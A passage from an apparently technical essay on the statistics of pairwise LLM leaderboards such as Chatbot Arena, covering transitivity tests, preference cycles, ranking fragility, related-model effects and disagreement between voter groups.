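Regenwetter and colleagues ran a similar test on 54 sets of choices, made by 18 people who each chose among three sets of five gambles. Only three sets of choices violated weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. The number of cycles was a poor predictor of which sets did so. Two of the sets with significant violations had only two circular triads each, while three others had four and still fitted an order well. The test takes margins into account, and several cycles built on near-ties are weaker evidence than a few built on clear wins.

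To test a single triad that we chose before seeing the results, we check whether each of its three wins is significant, because a cycle needs all three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 220 votes to 180. A win rate of 55% in 400 votes is two standard errors above 50%, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. All three wins pass, so the cycle is significant.

A significant cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who lets a student name two possible meeting places and always picks the closer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her order of preference is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over time she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although she follows a consistent order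 every day. Groups of voters with different tastes can produce the same pattern on a leaderboard. The cycle in the majority results is then real, and no ranking fits it, but it is caused by disagreement between voters.

If the test finds no significant cycle, the models may have a clear order, or there may be too few votes to tell. To support an order, we have to start from the opposite assumption. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, provides a test that does this. For each triad, take the three win rates around the circle: A over B, B over C and C over A. For a win rate r based on n votes, let

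D(r) = 2n × [r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r))]

D is 0 at 50% and grows as the rate moves away from 50% in either direction. For each triad, we add up D separately for the rates above and below 50% and keep the smaller sum. This sum measures the evidence against the cycle that best fits the votes. Toyoda's statistic T is the lowest of these sums across all triads. If T is above 4.23, we can reject, at the 5% level, the assumption that there is no order. The threshold is 2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level.

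Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 220 votes to 180. Around the circle, the win rates are 55%, 55% and 45%. Each has

D = 800 × [0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9] = 4.0

The two rates above 50% contribute a total of 8.0 and the one below contributes 4.0, so T is 4.0. This is less than 4.23, so the test does not affirm the order, even though all three majorities agree with it. With the same win rates, about 425 votes per pair would be enough for the test to affirm it.

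The limit is as high as 4.23 because the test has to allow for the most misleading case, in which A and B are evenly matched, B and C are evenly matched, and C always beats A. Weak stochastic transitivity fails here, but luck can make C appear to beat B and B appear to beat A, which would give a perfect order. The test keeps the chance of such a mistake close to 5%.

An older procedure, from Björn Haddenhorst and colleagues in 2021, combines separate tests for each pair. Its guarantee holds only if every true win rate differs from 50% by more than a margin set in advance. In Toyoda's simulations of the deceptive case, its error rate was well above 5% and rose with the number of votes. It was generally better than Toyoda's test at confirming an order in which every win rate was 55%, but we can't assume that win rates at the top of a leaderboard are that far from 50%.

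Toyoda's test is hard to pass there too. For the ten evenly spaced models in the Arena example, reaching T = 4.23 would take about 17,000 votes per pair, or 760,000 in total, even if every observed win rate matched its true value. A leaderboard may therefore have too few votes to confirm its order even if it has no significant cycles.

The test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, and Toyoda leaves uneven and missing comparisons to future work. On Arena, one could take a small group of models in which every pair has been compared, drop the ties, and randomly discard votes until every pair has as many as the pair with the fewest. This is valid, but if one pair has 100 votes and the rest have 5,000, the test would use only 2% of the votes for each of the others.

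### Searching through many triads

A board contains many triads, any of which could appear to form a cycle by chance. If we test the product rule at the 5% level on each of the 120 triads among ten models, we should expect six false alarms even if the models follow the rule. With the roughly 11,600 complete triads estimated earlier for the 129-model Arena log, we should expect about 580.

Significance tests for cycles produce fewer false alarms, because all three wins in a cycle have to be significant. For three equal models, the probability of a significant cycle is 2 × 0.05³, or one in 4,000. The risk is small for a single triad or a top ten, but 129 equal models form 349,504 triads and would produce about 87 significant cycles by chance. A real leaderboard has far fewer chance cycles, since most of its models are not close in strength.

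Examples of intransitivity are therefore easy to find in a large dataset. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three early open models in Arena data whose observed win rates violate weak stochastic transitivity: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. Whether new votes would show the same violation depends on the margins, the number of votes and the number of other triads that could have been chosen.

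The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. For the triad with win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, X² would then need these numbers of votes to be significant:

| Triads tested | Limit for X² | Votes needed per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.84 | about 125 |
| 120 | 12.5 | about 410 |
| 11,600 | 21.1 | about 690 |

This correction is stricter than necessary because the triads overlap. Among ten models, each pair belongs to eight triads, so one lucky result can affect all eight. To account for the overlap, we can simulate votes, find the largest X² of any triad on each simulated board, and check how often it is at least as large as the maximum on the real board. If we only want to know whether one score per model is enough, we can compute a single X² for the whole group without searching the triads.

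Toyoda's test needs no correction for the number of triads either. A board passes only if there is enough evidence of order in every triad, so adding triads creates more ways to fail without making a lucky pass more likely. Toyoda proves that the worst-case error rate is exactly the same for any number of models. However, confirming the order of more models generally takes more votes or clearer margins.

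None of these corrections helps if we choose the models because their results look circular. It is safer to search for triads that seem circular in one half of the votes and test them in the other half.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A leaderboard can also be fragile without containing any cycles. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change the model in first place. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. They then dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores exactly. The refit confirms every change they report, but their method could miss a smaller set of votes with the same effect.

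| Data | Votes or games to drop | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
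| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, and dropping three changed which models were in the top five. Both votes dropped to change first place were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit because the fit compares actual results with expected ones. Losing to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time puts a model 0.9 of a win below its expected result, compared with 0.5 for losing to an equal opponent.

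MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions are carefully designed and its judges are experts. Another likely reason is that it compares only six models, with a clearer gap between the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Huang and colleagues found that fragility depends on how close the scores are.

The percentages also depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose two models have met 10,000 times and one leads by 5,100 votes to 4,900, which is two standard deviations above an even split. Reversing the result means removing 201 of the leader's wins, or 2% of the votes. With a million votes, an equally significant lead would be 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 0.2% of the votes would reverse it. So a tiny percentage doesn't by itself show that a ranking is unreliable. In Chatbot Arena, though, removing just two votes can change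 the leader, so readers should treat the top two models as practically tied.

Fragility and intransitivity are separate problems. If one model has 1,001 wins against another and 999 losses, their ranking is very fragile, because removing three of the leader's wins reverses it. But two models can't form a cycle or break the product rule. More votes would either separate them or confirm that they are nearly equal.

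The product rule can also fail when first place is hard to change. With win rates of 60%, 60% and 55% and equal votes per pair, the rule fails however many votes we collect. Yet we would have to remove 5% of all the votes to move A out of first place, a larger share than it took in any dataset that Huang and colleagues tested.

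## What human votes on language models show

Arena votes contain cycles, but few researchers have measured them. No published study appears to report Landau's h, flow hierarchy or reaching centrality for Arena data. One study counts circular triads, from which we can calculate h, and another uses the Hodge decomposition to find the cyclic share. Others test how well one score per model predicts the votes.

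### Cycles in the majority results

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting rules to 33,000 early Arena conversations with 20 models. GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and ChatGLM-6B, all in the lower half of the ranking, formed a cycle.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* describes a cycle among better-known models in Arena's vision data. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp was a *Condorcet winner* in the same data, meaning that it beat every other model more than half the time. The researchers found a Condorcet winner in every dataset they examined. No other structural assumption, including a complete order, held in all of them.

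A Condorcet winner is enough for someone who only wants the best model, but it does not guarantee a clear order among the others. Suppose one of ten models beats all the others, and each of the other nine beats four of its eight remaining rivals. Then h is 0.27, the average when coin tosses decide every matchup. The researchers also treated the observed win rates as exact. If the top two models are nearly equal, a few more votes could remove the Condorcet winner, just as they could remove a cycle.

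Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted 393 circular triads in 244,978 Arena contests among 57 models. If every pair had a winner, T_max is 7,714 and

h = 1 − 393/7,714 = 0.95

Any pairs without a winner would lower this figure under the coin-toss rule, because the count leaves out triads that include them. Daynauth and colleagues also studied SLAM, a smaller and more evenly sampled dataset with 11 models and about 52 contests per pair. It has 19 circular triads out of 165, which gives an h of 0.65.

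They ran Kendall's significance test on both datasets and concluded that the inconsistencies are insignificant. But this test compares the results with coin tosses, which would produce about 7,300 circular triads among 57 models, so it shows only that the models have some order.

The 393 circular triads are better compared with the number that a single score per model would produce. If the 57 models were evenly spaced over 400 Elo points and their scores were exactly right, about 230 circular triads would appear by chance with 100 decisive votes per pair, and about 480 with 50. The real data average 153 contests per pair, including ties, but some models had 30,416 contests and others only 954, so many pairs must have had far fewer than the average. The 393 circular triads are therefore not good evidence against single scores.

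### What it means to keep 77% of triples

Daynauth and colleagues also compared four ways of turning the votes into a ranking. Besides Bradley-Terry and Elo, they tested Glicko, which extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is, and a Markov chain, in which random walkers tend to move from losers to winners. They looked for triples of models in which A beats B and B beats C, and checked whether each ranking ordered them A, B, C.

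| Method | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | Prediction score (F1), Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.29% | 56.67% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68.24% | 52.5% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 56.54% | 53.33% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.38% | 51.67% | 0.77 |

The first figure, 77%, measures how far a ranking agrees with the majority results, not how many of Arena's triads are transitive. Among the Arena triads in which every pair had a winner, 98.7% were transitive. A circular triad contains three chains (A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B), and a ranking can keep only one of them. Because of the 393 circular triads, a ranking would have to break only about 3% of all chains, so cycles explain little of the 23% that Bradley-Terry broke.

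The rest comes from rankings that contradict majorities that do fit an order. A chain breaks if the ranking contradicts either of its two results, so a ranking that contradicts 12% of majorities at random would keep about 0.88 × 0.88, or 77%, of the chains. Some of those contradictions may make the ranking more accurate. If A leads B by 51 votes to 49 but does worse than B against every other model, the Bradley-Terry fit may rank B higher, and B may well be the better model.

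The measure also ignores margins, so it cannot show whether the scores imply the right odds. A method that keeps more triples doesn't necessarily predict better, either. Elo kept fewer triples than Bradley-Terry but had a higher F1 score, which compares predicted with actual wins in votes that Daynauth and colleagues held back.

### The cyclic share of Arena votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, ran almost exactly the test that the previous section recommends. Xing used the same 57,477 Arena votes in which Huang and colleagues could change the leader by removing two votes. Xing excluded ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

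Xing added half a win to each side of every pair, calculated the cyclic share with each pair weighted by its votes, and compared it with the shares in 2,000 boards simulated from the fitted scores. The real share was 4.2% and the simulated shares averaged 2.5%, so random error alone could account for more than half of the real share. However, only 0.8% of the simulated boards had a share as high as 4.2%. A likelihood-ratio test, which is similar to X², gave nearly the same result.

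The excess appears only when many small departures are added together. The largest discrepancy in any one triad was about three standard errors, which is not unusual among so many triads. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that single scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This corresponds to a typical error of about 15 Elo points, or two percentage points in the win rate of closely matched models.

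The result depends on how ties are counted. Counting them as half wins, as Arena does, raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. If the data also include pairs with fewer votes, the excess is no longer significant at all. Xing suggests that ties weaken the signal because each one pulls a pair's log-odds towards zero.

The 74 pairs are also only 15% of the 496 that 32 models can form, and Arena chose to sample all of them heavily. The simulation used only the Bradley-Terry curve, and a curve of another shape might fit better, so Xing's conclusion that no single score per model could produce these win rates is too strong. A cyclic remainder can also exist even when no majorities form a cycle.

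### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues looked for departures from the choice rule behind single scores in cases where an old theory predicts them. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected to the rule with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Someone choosing between them can compare the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than its general appeal suggests. Choosing between one of them and a different kind of music depends more on taste.

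Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models by how closely they are related. They used public names and documentation to do this before looking at any votes. Of the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, 17 are versions of one model, 49 are different sizes from one generation, and 119 are other pairs from the same lab. They then added a multiplier to the Bradley-Terry formula:

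ln odds(A over B) = k × (s(A) − s(B))

For unrelated models, k is 1. Each kind of relative has its own k, estimated from the votes at the same time as the scores. A k above 1 means that votes between relatives are further from an even split than the scores imply.

In the log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, the multiplier k was 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted 70% to 76%.

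Llama 3 70B and 8B, the pair from the first section, are a clear example. The 70B model's direct win rate is 64.7%, but the scores imply 60.3%. The difference is about eight times the standard error of the direct rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In Elo points, the direct rate corresponds to a gap of 105 instead of 73. Plain scores also give yi-large-preview a 55% chance against yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

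Bakshi and colleagues also compared direct and indirect results for many pairs at once, without fitting any multipliers. For unrelated models, direct log-odds were 0.99 times the log-odds implied by shared opponents, almost exactly as the product rule requires. For models from the same lab, the ratio was 1.28 for different versions, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for other pairs.

### The replication and the tie checks

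A second Arena release, with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025, supports the general finding. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). But under the stricter requirement of 50 decisive votes per pair, each multiplier's interval includes or nearly includes 1, so these data don't establish the size of the effect for each kind of relative.

How the fit treats ties matters more:

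| Votes and tie rule | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Voters call ties in 44% of contests between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When voters do choose between such near-copies, the better one wins more often than the scores predict. Counting ties as half wins combines these opposite effects, so the multipliers move towards 1. The row that counts ties this way is the relevant one for Arena's published scores, and its multiplier for versions raises a predicted 70% only to 73%.

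Bakshi and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Arena samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors, so a change in voters over time could make relatives look unusual. But the multipliers hardly changed when each model had a separate score for each week, and dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The effect also persisted when the data were limited to English prompts, to code prompts, or to prompts without code.

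### Why near-copies are easier to separate

One explanation is that related models share strengths and weaknesses. If both answers to a prompt are unusually good or bad together, the shared part cancels in the comparison and leaves less random variation. Let ρ be the correlation between these variations for two related models. If unrelated models have no such correlation, the multiplier is approximately

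k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several answers side by side, provides some independent support for this. After adjustment, ratings of two versions of one model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models.

Similar wording also predicts decisive votes. In the 2025 release, knowing the models' families added almost nothing to that prediction. In a 2024 release with 106,134 votes, similar formatting was the better predictor, and the families still added information. Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell whether people judge similar answers more sharply or whether different voters care about qualities that models in the same family share.

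Their result conflicts with Xing's explanation. Xing assumes that voters have limited attention and may miss a large difference between two answers if it takes effort to notice. The log-odds then equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention voters give it, plus any default preference. Uneven attention breaks the product rule. If voters notice C's faults more easily beside B than beside A, a single score can even rank B above A although A beats both B and C, as in the earlier example with win rates of 52%, 60% and 75%.

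Bakshi and colleagues point out that, on this account, votes should be less decisive for pairs that are hard to tell apart, yet they are more decisive for near-copies. Xing's theory could accommodate this by assuming that voters pay more attention to near-copies, but then it no longer predicts anything about them. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate quality, attention and default preferences. Bakshi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing the family labels in advance, so they can use the votes to test a specific prediction.

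Family relationships between models account for only a small part of the overall misfit. Across the 2,650 pairs, X² was 1.71 times the value expected if single scores were right, an excess of roughly 1,800. The three family multipliers improve the fit by 178 on a comparable scale, about a tenth of that excess. With an average of 430 votes per pair, a ratio of 1.71 corresponds to typical errors of about two percentage points in predicted win rates, the same size as in Xing's data. Some of the excess may come from people who voted many times, because their votes are not independent.

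### Models that can represent cycles

If the remaining errors came from stable cycles, a model that can represent cycles should predict new votes better. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with a *general preference model*, which gives each language model several numbers instead of one. It combines these numbers differently for each pair, which makes cycles possible.

Prediction error was measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Plain Bradley-Terry scores with an allowance for ties had a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. The general preference model and two other flexible alternatives reduced this by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs they had not seen. Cycles in past votes therefore barely helped to predict new votes.

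This is weaker evidence against cycles than it sounds. Perfectly correcting an error of two percentage points in a nearly even contest would reduce the prediction loss by only about 0.8 thousandths per decisive vote. The general preference model also has to estimate hundreds of parameters from the votes, and errors in those estimates can cancel a real gain. Cycles may still exist, but the test shows that any are too small or too unstable to be useful for prediction.

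*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had relaxed the one-score rule in another way. It allowed the variation in two models' performance to be correlated, so the same score gap could imply different odds for different pairs. The data contained about 1.37 million Arena contests between 129 models. Allowing correlations cut the typical error from 29.7 to 17.4 wins per pair on the votes used for fitting. On the 10% of data held back, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1 and a second measure of error got worse, so most of the apparent improvement was overfitting.

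Ameli and colleagues stress that correlations reveal groups of similar models and affect the rankings. But their 30 variants produced very similar rankings, with Kendall's τ between 0.96 and 1. Even at 0.96, only about 2% of the pairs of models change order, and the changes were mainly among lower-ranked models. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the same approach, it did worse than plain scores on unseen pairs.

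### Correcting the odds leaves the order alone

The family multipliers improved predictions on held-out votes, but mostly because of ties. Bakshi and colleagues' full correction adds six parameters, three for decisiveness and three for how often relatives tie. On a random fifth of the votes, it improved prediction by 0.96 thousandths per vote, of which the tie terms alone accounted for 0.91. Plain scores put the log-odds between relatives about 9% too close to even, but the decisiveness terms reduced that error to about 4%.

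In a harder test, Bakshi and colleagues checked whether multipliers learned from old models work for new ones. They kept the multipliers from the 2023–24 log fixed, fitted scores to only the 2025 votes between unrelated models, and used both to predict the 2025 votes between relatives. The gain in the odds was 0.14 thousandths, with an interval from −2.92 to +1.68, so the test was inconclusive. The old multipliers also tended to overcorrect. The best single multiplier for all relatives among the newer models was about 1.1, although its interval in the 2025 data included 1. These results therefore don't support multiplying the score gap between two new versions by 1.37.

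Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 log, the corrected and plain scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and never by more than eight, and no two versions or sizes swapped places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the order.

This stability is not separate evidence against cycles, because a positive multiplier changes the size of a lead but never its direction, so a model with such multipliers cannot represent a cycle. The correlations that Ameli and colleagues added cannot reverse a lead either. But the clearest failure in these votes also leaves the direction of the lead unchanged. Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B whether its win rate is 60.3% or 64.7%, so counting cycles cannot detect the error.

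More votes against other opponents would not correct it either. In simulations based on their fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that the predicted win rate between related models stays about 2.5 percentage points off, however many such votes are added. About 260 direct votes between the two models are enough to estimate their win rate with a typical error of three percentage points, and more direct votes reduce that error.

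## Misleading scores that leave no cycle

A leaderboard's scores can match the pooled votes almost perfectly and still be wrong for many of the people who voted. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 84.5% of the time, as the product rule requires. The other 40% have exactly the reverse preferences. Pooling the votes gives these win rates:

| Voters | A over B | B over C | A over C |
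| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (60%) | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| Minority (40%) | 30% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Everyone | 54% | 54% | 56.9% |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 53.6% | 53.6% | 57.2% |

The majority network has no cycle, so Landau's h is 1. The fitted scores reproduce each pooled win rate to within half a percentage point, and the cyclic share is only 0.5%. At these win rates, X² would need about 25,000 votes per pair to become significant. Yet two in five voters would rank the models in the opposite order. The fitted gaps are also wrong for both groups of voters. Neighbouring models are only 25 Elo points apart in the fit, but the majority puts A 147 points above B, and the minority puts B above A by the same amount.

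### Different voters behind identical results

More votes of the same kind would not reveal the split. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations of voters who rank six models, a to f. In one, 60% of voters have the order a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% have the reverse. The other has ten equal groups, each with a different order, chosen so that the pairwise results are the same. In both populations, each model beats every later one in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. Both therefore have a Landau's h of 1 and a cyclic share of 0.22, and no measure that uses only pairwise totals can distinguish them. But in the population with ten groups, every voter who tries the top three models, a, b and c, will find their favourite among them. In the divided population, 40% of voters would be trying the three models they like least.

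Pooled win rates can also hide how strongly people prefer one model. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 99% of the time. A wins 54.4% of the votes. But A is 382 Elo points ahead in the first group and B is 798 points ahead in the second, so B leads by 90 points when averaged across users. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite an earlier proof that one vote per user cannot determine which model has the higher average, however many users vote. They prove that repeated votes by the same user on the same task can determine it, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. This average may not be the right target, because someone who picks B 99% of the time may find the difference easy to see without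 caring much about it.

### Condorcet's paradox

Disagreement can also produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of the professor whose order of preference changes with the day. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the classic case, in which three equal groups of voters hold the professor's three orders, ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each again by a two-thirds majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies this case to answers from language models.

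Such a cycle needs a particular kind of disagreement. Voters with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the three results in the circle. Voters with the other three orders agree with only one. If q is the share of voters with the orders ABC, BCA or CAB, the three win rates around the circle add up to

2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

All three win rates must exceed ½, so q must exceed ½. Their sum can't exceed 2, so at least one of them is two-thirds or less. Disagreement between consistent voters therefore could not explain three win rates of 70%. Liu and colleagues gave the six possible orders random shares of the voters and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

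Real voters are less consistent, which makes these cycles faint. Suppose the votes in each of Condorcet's groups follow a Bradley-Terry model with win rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%. A then beats B 70% of the time in the first and third groups but only 15.5% of the time in the second, where B is first and A is last. The pooled rate is

(70% + 70% + 15.5%) / 3 = 51.8%

B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. At these win rates, all three wins would be significant only with about 2,000 votes per pair. If the win rate between neighbours within each group is 60% instead of 70%, the pooled rates drop to 50.3%. Voters can therefore disagree a great deal and leave hardly any detectable cycles.

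### Users whom the top of the board leaves out

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard for a leaderboard whose users disagree. A ranking is *locally stable* if, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In their divided population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the ranking from a to f is not locally stable.

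Arena's votes don't include full rankings from individual users, so the researchers simulated them. They took 20 leading models from Arena's 2025 vote release and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user was given one category's ranking with random changes. When the changes were small, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking was not locally stable at k = 4 or k = 5. With moderate changes it was unstable only at k = 5, and with large changes it was stable. Two methods that Haghtalab and colleagues designed for local stability were stable throughout. However, they required dozens of comparisons from some simulated users, whereas early Arena users cast fewer than three votes each on average.

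Judging by the listed rankings, the failure seems to have a fairly harmless cause. The March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is sixth overall but first in two categories that together contain 30% of the simulated users. That share is more than a fifth and a quarter but less than a third, which matches a failure at k = 5 and k = 4 only. The second choice is Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of these categories and ChatGPT-4o in the other, and these models are first and second overall. The users whom the ranking fails would therefore still find their second choice in its top two places.

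Sampling error also adds to the apparent disagreement. A category with 2% of the release's 136,000 votes has about 100 votes involving each of the 53 models, which gives each score a standard error of at least 35 points.

### Does each language need its own ranking?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement on Arena is severe and mainly due to language. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes from the same 2025 release, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages.

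Moondra and colleagues report that most decisive votes cancel out, because someone else cast the opposite vote on the same pair of models. They put the share at nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72% in the text. But many votes cancel in any close contest, even if all voters are alike. If a pair splits 60–40, the 40 votes for the loser offset 40 of the winner's, so 80% cancel. The scores in their fit span 277 points. If 52 models were spread evenly over that range and every voter shared the same scores, about 75% of the votes would cancel, so the reported 72% is not evidence that scores differ between voters.

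They also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. Only 50 Elo points separated these models on Arena's website in May 2026, which Moondra and colleagues convert to a 53% win rate for the first model against the fiftieth. The correct figure is 57%. Their conversion table uses powers of e rather than the Elo scale's powers of 10, so it gives 73% for a 400-point lead instead of 91%. With 1,000 votes, a 57% win rate is easy to distinguish from an even split because it is more than four standard errors away. In the votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which implies a win rate of 82%.

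They fitted separate rankings for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes. Their main evidence about language is that grouping by language increased the spread between the highest and lowest scores by two orders of magnitude, which they interpret as agreement among people who use the same language.

However, small groups of votes produce widely spread scores even when voters don't agree. If 52 equally good models share 1,000 votes, each appears in about 38, and sampling error alone would spread their scores over roughly 250 points. With 50 votes, many models win or lose every contest, so their best-fitting scores are infinite. A spread 100 times as wide as that of the overall ranking would be about 28,000 points, or odds of 10⁶⁹ to 1, which suggests that the fit has no finite solution rather than that voters have firm opinions.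 Moondra and colleagues found smaller spreads in random groups of votes, but they don't give the size of those groups, so the comparison doesn't settle whether agreement among voters caused the wider spreads.

The language rankings also gave higher probabilities to the actual winners, but Moondra and colleagues measured this on the votes they had used for fitting. With 50 votes and up to 51 adjustable scores, a close fit is almost guaranteed. Some of the resulting orders have no support in the votes. In Italian creative writing, for example, the fit ranks four models in a single order. Moondra and colleagues point out that voters compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4.1 Mini, and o3 with an Amazon Nova model, but never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

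They found that five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability of winning, and they highlight the results for a threshold of 65%. At that threshold, an algorithm chose the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge from 389 candidates. A vote counts as covered if any of the five covers it, so the Thai ranking can cover a vote on an English prompt.

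Rankings with exaggerated gaps pass this test easily. If every gap is over 107 points, a ranking covers every vote that agrees with its order. Together with its exact reverse, it would cover all the votes. Five such rankings in random order would cover, on average,

1 − (½)⁵ = 96.9%

The 96% is therefore not evidence that voters fall into five groups.

Some of their findings still hold. The overall ranking is a poor guide to individual votes, because it gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of them. A probability that high requires a lead of 147 points, which few pairs of these models have, so the ranking would be a poor guide even if all voters agreed. They are also right to warn about models that no votes connect. Preferences may well differ by language, but their figures don't show by how much. Such a difference also need not be one of taste, since Polish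 speakers might prefer a model because it writes better Polish.

### Evidence from languages and age groups

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* also divides the 2025 votes by language. It has 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese, covering 23 models. The results differed most between languages for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Opus won a majority of the English votes and Gemini won a majority in each of the other three languages, but those three majorities come from only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. If two models are evenly matched in every language, the results in the three smaller groups will all differ from the English result about one time in eight, so a few such reversals are likely among 253 pairs of models.

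In a more convincing test, the same researchers chose a mixture of models to maximise the lowest win rate in any language, then checked it on votes they had held back. The mixture did better than the standard choice in the languages where that choice did worst, so at least some of the differences between languages seem to be stable.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, recorded their age, ethnicity and politics, and asked them to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the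 US and tenth in the UK.

Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences could move them several places. But that applies to all three kinds of group, so it doesn't easily explain why age made about twice as much difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, so even a model that is very likely the best overall need not be every group's favourite.

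### One network per group

The remedy is to split the votes by a label, such as prompt language, task or month, chosen without looking at the results. We build a majority network and fit scores for each group, then compare the rankings with a measure such as Kendall's τ. In the opening example, h is 1 in both groups, but τ between their rankings is −1. Comparing groups also takes far fewer votes than looking for a misfit in the pooled results. With 25 votes from each group on A against B, win rates of 70% and 30% are three standard errors apart.

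Splitting the votes by language leaves fewer in each network. The 2,565 Chinese votes on 23 models amount to about ten per pair. With so few, many arrows will point the wrong way by chance and create cycles. The scores are steadier because each model has about 220 votes. Even so, the gap between two models would have to differ by about 70 Elo points between Chinese and English for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

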